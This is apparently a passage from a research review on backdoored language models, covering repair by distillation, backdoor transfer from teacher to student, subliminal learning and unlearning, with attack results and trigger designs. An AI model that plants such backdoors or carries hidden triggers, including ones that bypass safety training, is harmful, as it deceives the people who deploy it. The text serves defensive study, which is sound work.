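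Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, made by applying two attacks, BadDLM and SHADOWMASK, to four diffusion models. They trained for 600 steps on 512 unlabelled prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the attacker's behaviour. The table gives the ASR for BadDLM's four behaviours on two models. Its last row gives the range for SHADOWMASK over all four models.

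| Attack and behaviour | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| BadDLM, malicious code | 100% and 97% | 0% and 0% |
| BadDLM, bypassing safety training | 89% and 87% | 5% and 4% |
| BadDLM, changed attributes of the answer | 88% and 99% | 0% and 0% |
| BadDLM, inserted content | 96% and 92% | 0% and 1% |
| SHADOWMASK, eight backdoors per model | 96% to 99% | 0% |

The mean ASR fell from 95% to 1%. The judge's average rating of answers to clean prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.57 to 3.56. The largest drop in rating was from 3.76 to 3.38, for the Dream-7B model with inserted content.

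The teacher has to behave well without the trigger, since the student copies whatever it does. In all but one of the reported settings, the backdoored models showed the attacker's behaviour on at most 4% of clean prompts. The exception was a LLaDA-8B model that complied with 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's ordinary weaknesses. After the repair, it complied with 5% of the requests that contained the trigger. Copying the teacher perfectly would have given about 18%, so either the training made the student more cautious than its teacher or the judge's ratings are inconsistent.

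The loss compares only the first predictions, before the model has filled in any part of the answer. This was enough for the backdoors Wang and colleagues tested, since they measured the ASR on complete answers. They also tried to build a BadDLM backdoor with little effect on the first predictions, but even a mild penalty on that effect reduced its ASR from 82% to 6%. A more successful version of this attack might escape both the search for the trigger and the repair.

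### If the suspected trigger is wrong

The suspicion score identified the correct token in 94% to 100% of prompts that contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues did not test what the repair does when the score identifies the wrong token, but the loss suggests it would do very little.

Suppose that at one position in the answer, the teacher gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.9 and the attacker's word 0.1. If the true trigger changes the student's probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence is about 3.8. An innocent word might change them only to 0.88 and 0.12, for a divergence of about 0.002. The second sum in the loss is zero at the start because the student and teacher are identical, so if training used the innocent word instead of the trigger, the student would have almost nothing to learn and the backdoor would remain. Training might also teach the student to ignore a word that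 matters.

Ding and colleagues retrained BERT on clean SST-2 texts with the string "cb" inserted, which was not the LWP attack's trigger. The ASR afterwards was practically unchanged for LWP (93.75%) and EP (93.53%). For BadNets it fell to 39.80%, compared with 65.02% after plain fine-tuning, which suggests that learning to ignore one rare string sometimes carries over to another.

False alarms could cause more errors than misplaced triggers. Wang and colleagues set the detector to flag about 5% of clean prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the detector will raise about 50 false alarms for every prompt that contains it. The defender should therefore look for a token that recurs among the flagged prompts, then insert it into unrelated clean prompts. A true trigger should make the first sum of the loss large on most of those prompts.

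Triggers of several words are a further problem because UNMASK scores one token at a time. With a three-word trigger, it detected at least 93% of prompts for three of BadDLM's behaviours, but only 61% for inserted content. Wang and colleagues did not test repair in this case. Inserting one word of the phrase might not activate the backdoor, in which case the repair would have little effect.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to avoid searching for the trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond cleanly when that trigger is present. If both backdoors use some of the same internal mechanisms, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one. This method has no teacher, and it depends on the two backdoors being similar enough inside the model. A word that UNMASK flags by mistake has no backdoor, so training the model to ignore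 it would probably not have the same benefit.

### Learning from poisoned texts

*BeDKD* (2025) uses distillation on poisoned texts as well as clean ones. To find the poisoned texts, it first trains a module on a small set of clean texts with flipped labels. This destroys the ordinary link between text and class but keeps the link between trigger and target class, which makes poisoned texts stand out. The method then alternates between "trust" distillation, which reinforces the student's ordinary behaviour on clean texts, and "punish" distillation, which suppresses the backdoor on the poisoned ones. In tests on three datasets, this reduced the ASR by 98% without a significant loss of clean accuracy. The defender needs data that contains some poisoned texts, which a user who received only the finished model may not have.

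A loss that only penalises the attacker's answer doesn't specify which answer should replace it. In a news classifier, for example, a trigger that used to produce "world" could produce "sport", and the ASR for "world" would still be zero. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes this problem in gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the attacker's answer less likely. The paper's method instead trains the model to give the same outputs and internal representations with and without the trigger.

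UNMASK's first loss term sets a similar target for the outputs. *BeDKD* combines its penalty with distillation on clean texts, but this distillation may not prevent the model's prediction from shifting to another wrong class when the trigger is present. Robust accuracy, which BackdoorBench measures for image networks, would reveal such a shift.

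## Training a new language model from a backdoored teacher

W2SDefense and UNMASK repair the backdoored language model. A user can also leave that model unchanged and train another one, the student, to imitate it. The student is usually a smaller pre-trained model from a source the user trusts, because training from random weights takes an enormous amount of text. Like the fresh students in the image experiments, it starts without the backdoor.

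### Text and probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. The student can train on the teacher's text or learn to match the teacher's full probability distribution at every position. Any teacher can supply text, including one that the user can reach only through a website. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's logits, and the two models must have largely the same vocabulary.

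If the teacher samples its text at a temperature of 1, both kinds of training give the same signal on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^T}\big[-\log p^S(y)\big] = -\sum_y p^T(y)\,\log p^S(y)$$

The left side is the expected loss on one sampled token $y$, and the right side is the loss for matching the full distribution. The loss on a sampled token is noisier. Suppose that a harmless word in a prompt raises the teacher's probability of starting its answer in French from 0.0001 to 0.001. In 10,000 sampled answers to such prompts, about ten would be in French, and a user who filters out French text would remove them all. The teacher's probabilities, however, contain the increase in all 10,000 cases.

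If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, neither the teacher's text nor its output probabilities show how it responds to the trigger. The backdoor can then pass to the student only if it also changes the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, and the student can learn a small change much more easily from probabilities than from text.

### Rare triggers and clean prompts

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* tests whether six existing backdoors pass to a student through clean prompts. The teachers were Llama 2 models that answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. The student, a clean Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, learned to match each teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Another language model judged the answers to 300 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful with the trigger (the attack success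 rate, or ASR) and without it.

| Trigger | Teacher, with / without | Student, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% / 2.7% | 0.7% / 3.0% |
| Any one of several strings | 10.3% / 5.0% | 4.3% / 4.3% |
| Several strings together | 36.7% / 5.3% | 3.7% / 4.3% |
| A phrase naming the year | 21.0% / 4.7% | 5.7% / 3.7% |
| Mention of a certain company | 19.3% / 3.3% | 5.0% / 2.0% |
| One word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% / 12.7% | 2.0% / 1.3% |

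No student had an ASR above 6%. The trigger raised the share of harmful answers by at most three percentage points, or nine answers out of 300, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Most of these teachers are a weak test, since their own ASR was only 10% to 37%. The last row is more convincing, because a backdoor that worked on 93.3% of requests in the teacher had almost no effect in the student. The trigger words appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all, which the paper gives as the reason the backdoors did not transfer.

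Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, provide a second test with stronger teachers. They distilled a larger model into a smaller one in each of three families: Qwen2.5 (3 billion weights to 0.5 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion to 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion to 1 billion). The backdoor made the teacher answer with a fixed refusal whenever the prompt contained the string "tq". During training, the string appeared at a random place between words for some teachers and always at the end of the instruction for others. The researchers trained all of each student's weights for two epochs on 3,000 prompts, using both the teacher's text and its probabilities.

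When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, the students' ASR was at most 2.4%, compared with 96% to 100% in the teachers. The student with 2.4% also refused 2.8% of prompts containing other odd strings, so its refusals were not specific to the trigger. This result matters most for removal, and it held in every family and for both placements. However, the training was short, and the linear model of distillation suggests that a weak transfer of the backdoor would take many more updates to become visible.

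Sumit and colleagues' main students were less capable than their teachers, scoring 37% to 46% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 55% to 64% for the teachers. The researchers attribute the drop to the students' smaller size, since Gemma students scored the same with and without triggers in their training data.

### When a few prompts contain the trigger

A user who collects prompts from the internet cannot be sure they are clean, so in the main experiment Sumit and colleagues put the trigger into 150 of the 3,000 prompts. The teacher answered those with its refusal. They compared the resulting students with two others. One learned from the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150. The other learned from the teacher's text but not its probabilities.

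A high ASR would not show what such a student has learned, because it might refuse any prompt with a strange string in it. Sumit and colleagues therefore tested six control strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv". They define selectivity as

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the share of prompts refused with the true trigger and $C_j$ the share refused with control string $j$. A model that responds only to the trigger scores 1. A model that treats all odd strings alike scores 0, whether it refuses all of them or none.

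One Llama teacher with an appended trigger refused 100% of prompts with the trigger and 91.2% of those with a control string, so its selectivity was $1.000 - 0.912 = 0.088$. Its student refused 98.4% with the trigger and 7.5% with the control string, for a selectivity of $0.984 - 0.075 = 0.909$. The two models had similar ASRs, but the teacher refused after almost any unusual ending, while the student had learned a much narrower rule.

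The table gives averages over three teachers for each row.

| Family and placement | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 16.1% | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5% | 95.0% | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 47.4% | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, appended | 100% | 96.9% | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
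| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 79.2% | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7% | 97.4% | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

With an appended trigger, the 150 examples were enough for the Llama and Gemma students to learn the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. Replacing the teacher with a clean one would therefore not have helped if the attacker also controlled the answers in those examples. The Qwen student, however, refused only about 10% of prompts with the trigger when trained without a teacher, compared with 95% after distillation. It is the smallest of the three students, but the families also differ in how they were pre-trained, so its size may not be the reason.

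The teacher mattered more when the trigger's position varied. Sumit and colleagues suggest that an appended trigger gives the student 150 consistent examples, while a trigger in the middle of a sentence appears in a different context each time.

For Qwen with an appended trigger, training on the teacher's text alone gave the student an ASR of 62% and a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the gain from full distillation. For Llama with a random trigger, text alone gave about half the gain. The 150 poisoned examples were the same with and without a teacher, so the difference must come from the 2,850 clean answers. The teacher's clean answers may contain traces of the backdoor, but they are also easier for the student to learn than human writing because they come from its own model family. The student's average loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's answers and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human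 ones, and this easier training may have left it more capacity for the poisoned examples. Training a student on answers from a clean copy of the same teacher would separate the two explanations. If that student learned the backdoor equally well, traces of the backdoor would not be needed to explain the gain.

The position of the trigger in the student's training data also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with an appended trigger still refused 44% to 89% of prompts with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of such prompts, but 85% to 88% when "tq" came at the end. Testing the students only with "tq" in the middle would have suggested that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

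The Qwen student's ASR for the appended trigger rose from 7.0% with 60 poisoned prompts to 95.0% with 150 and 97.9% with 300. The total stayed at 3,000 prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned prompts matters. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoning suggesting that the number matters. If that holds here, 150 poisoned prompts could have a similar effect in a collection of 300,000, or 0.05% of the total.

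### Triggers made of common words

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* also tests triggers made of several common words. Each word appears often in the transfer set, but the words seldom appear together. The teacher behaves normally on nearly all prompts, but each word alone slightly raises the probability that the teacher will produce the attacker's behaviour. In the linear model, the trigger feature $b$ is then small but nonzero in a large share of clean prompts.

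In the main experiments, a Llama-3.2-3B student learned to match the output probabilities of a Llama-3.1-8B teacher. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and the other made it answer in French. The trigger was three words common in Alpaca, and the students were trained on Alpaca or one of three other public datasets. Each cell gives the share of answers showing the attacker's behaviour, first with the trigger and then without it.

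| Transfer set | Harmful answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, for comparison | 99.0% / 3.1% | 92.1% / 4.4% |
| Alpaca | 23.9% / 1.9% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| ShareGPT, real conversations | 7.8% / 2.2% | 13.4% / 3.5% |
| CodeAlpaca, programming | 8.9% / 2.3% | 50.2% / 1.9% |
| OpenMathInstruct2, mathematics | 24.0% / 15.8% | 10.6% / 0.2% |

The French results are the clearest evidence of transfer, since students of a clean teacher almost never answered in French. A student distilled from a clean teacher on ShareGPT or CodeAlpaca answered 9% of the harmful requests without any trigger, so the rates of 7.8% and 8.9% with the trigger are no worse than an ordinary student's. On Alpaca the clean rate was 10%, and the backdoor clearly raised it. When the attacker chose words from several collections at once, the ASR for harmful answers on ShareGPT rose to as much as 59.9%.

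To check the explanation, the experimenters removed every Alpaca prompt containing any of the three words, then put them back in stages. Transfer increased with the share of these prompts. Most of it came from prompts with just one of the words, which are far more common than prompts with two or three.

The student's learning rate also had a large effect on the ASR. With all weights trainable, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased the ASR for harmful answers from 23.9% to 59.6% but lowered the MMLU score from 60% to 51%. With LoRA, raising the rate tenfold increased the ASR from 22.9% to 48.2% and lowered the MMLU score by only two points, so a user who tunes the learning rate on ordinary benchmarks would have little reason to avoid the higher rate.

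These students all learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's sampled answers would probably transfer less of the backdoor behaviour, since those answers seldom show it and a user could delete the ones that do, but the experiments do not compare the two methods.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, had earlier found a similar contrast in text classification. They distilled larger BERT, GPT-2 and OPT models into smaller ones on clean data. On customer reviews, the ASR of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. Trigger words chosen with the help of a simulated student had an ASR between 60% and 99.8% across nine students and five tasks.

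Much of that may not be transfer from the teacher. The attacker picks trigger words that occur in the training data only with the target class. In customer reviews, one trigger was "bonus" with "faster", and such words push any competent classifier towards a positive label. Cheng and colleagues report that the triggers still worked when the teacher was clean, as happened with the image patterns that Wang and Zhao criticised. The teacher did have some effect, since the ASR of one student rose from about 50% to 90% as the teacher's influence on training increased. Measuring the size of that effect would require the clean-teacher control used for image models.

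### Unrelated data and a shared base model

A teacher can also pass a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their set-up. The experimenter gives a teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a student trains only on those numbers. After training, the student is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

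The effect depends on the student's starting weights. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to connections that have no meaning in themselves but exist in both models because the models started out identical.

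A short calculation shows why identical starting weights matter. Let the student start from weights $\theta$ and the teacher have weights $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One update on half the squared difference, at learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is

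$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The update therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights whenever $\Delta$ has any effect on the output, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different weights has different derivatives, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, both initially zero, and its response to the trigger depends only on the first. The attacker sets the first weight to 10. Ordinary prompts of type A have the output $0.1w_1 + w_2$, so the teacher's output on them is 1. A student trained on type A alone matches this at roughly $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.99$, which gives it 1% of the backdoor. If the transfer set also contains prompts of type B, with the output $0.1w_1 - w_2$, the only exact match is $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0$. The student eventually acquires the whole backdoor, although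 its first weight converges a hundred times more slowly than its second. In the earlier linear model, clean prompts gave the trigger weight no gradient, but here that weight slightly affects ordinary outputs, so training on clean prompts can transfer the backdoor.

### Backdoors in number sequences

Unlike a love of cats, a backdoor affects a model's behavior only under a certain condition. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student also learns this condition. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B model to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then had this teacher continue number sequences and trained a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B to match its probabilities on 90,000 of them. The sequences contained no names and no French.

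The table gives the share of answers in French, averaged over three pairs of teacher and student.

| Prompt | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names used to train the teacher | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Other women's names | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Men's names or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

So a student can acquire both a backdoor's behaviour and the condition that activates it from data that contains neither the trigger nor anything like it. The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% on the first kind of prompt.

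The set-up favoured transfer in two ways. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the number sequences most typical of the backdoored teacher compared with the original model, which an ordinary user would not do. They also trained the teacher and the students with LoRA on the attention layers only. When they applied LoRA of the same size to all layers, no student answered in French more than 1.0% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the stronger claim, in its title, that subliminal learning in general is an artifact of LoRA. *Beyond Owls* shows that transfer depends heavily on the LoRA settings, but it includes no student that trained all its weights, so it cannot show whether that claim holds for backdoors.

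Training on text also transferred the backdoor, but far less efficiently. A student trained on sampled number sequences needed 4.5 million of them, fifty times as many. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The comparison is rough because this teacher used a fixed vector added to one layer instead of LoRA. Still, the result is consistent with text containing the same signal with much more noise. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a related finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer of simple traits through text depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Masking those tokens removed most of the effect.

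Another experiment in *Beyond Owls* shows that training a student on sampled text can transfer less than matching the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had learned to predict four numbers computed by a small random network, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those numbers. The predictions of a student that matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38%. Those of a student trained on text sampled from the teacher explained none, although this student always answered in the correct format of four whole numbers.

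### Choosing the student

A user who wants to avoid passing on a teacher's backdoor should probably choose a student with a different base model. Models in the same family can have different weights, as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-0.5B do, and the student models of Sumit and colleagues learned nothing about the trigger from clean prompts. Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher's unrelated answers to pass on its improved ability to count letters. The score of a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a student from another family, Nemotron, ended at 9.5%, about where it had started. They did not repeat this comparison with the backdoor, so the advice rests on evidence about other traits.

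A shared base model does not guarantee transfer either. In the test of six existing backdoors, the students were Llama 2 models like their teachers, but hardly any of the backdoor behavior transferred to them.

Changing the base model does not protect against triggers made of common words, which reach the student through the prompts. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, the French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company, with an ASR of 68.6%. With the harmful-answer backdoor, however, the Mistral student answered about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it had become somewhat less likely to refuse but had not learned to answer only when the trigger was present.

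Training on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities should reduce backdoor transfer by both routes, and it works even when the two models have different vocabularies. However, it also transfers less of the teacher's ordinary knowledge, and none of these experiments measures that trade-off for a backdoored teacher.

### Distilling a model that has unlearned a capability

A similar question about starting weights comes up in research on unlearning, which tries to remove an unwanted capability, such as knowledge about weapons, from a language model. Existing methods mostly suppress the capability, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that the capability is much harder to restore in a new student trained on the suppressed model's outputs.

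Lee and colleagues started with two small models of the same design, one that had learned English and Korean and one that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages until hardly any difference remained, and did the same with a student that started from random weights. Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the random student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. This matters for every repair method, because it shows that two networks can agree almost perfectly in their outputs, even on the inputs in question, and still differ in what remains in their weights. The same happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted capability was multiplication and division.

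In practice nobody has a perfect English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used three standard unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted capability, then distilled the resulting models into randomly initialized students. These students again resisted retraining far better than their teachers. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was poor. One method left the arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and that teacher's student relearned multiplication and division faster than the other students.

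Training a language model from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the size used to initialise a new network. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is a copy of its teacher, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a newly initialised network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. A larger $\alpha$ made the student more resistant to retraining but also made distillation take longer. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation.

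The method also slowed relearning in a more realistic task, which was to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. However, the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and ordinary ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

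The main experiments do not include backdoors. Unlearning starts from examples of the unwanted capability, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. However, a backdoored model already behaves normally on clean prompts, so the defender may be able to skip the suppression step and go straight to damage and distillation, as Pang and colleagues did with image classifiers.

The relearning test could show whether a repaired language model still contains part of a backdoor. An experimenter would train the repaired model and a model that never had the backdoor on a few examples with the original trigger, then compare how quickly their ASRs rise. A much faster rise in the repaired model would mean that part of the backdoor was still in its weights, even if its ASR had been near zero before the test.
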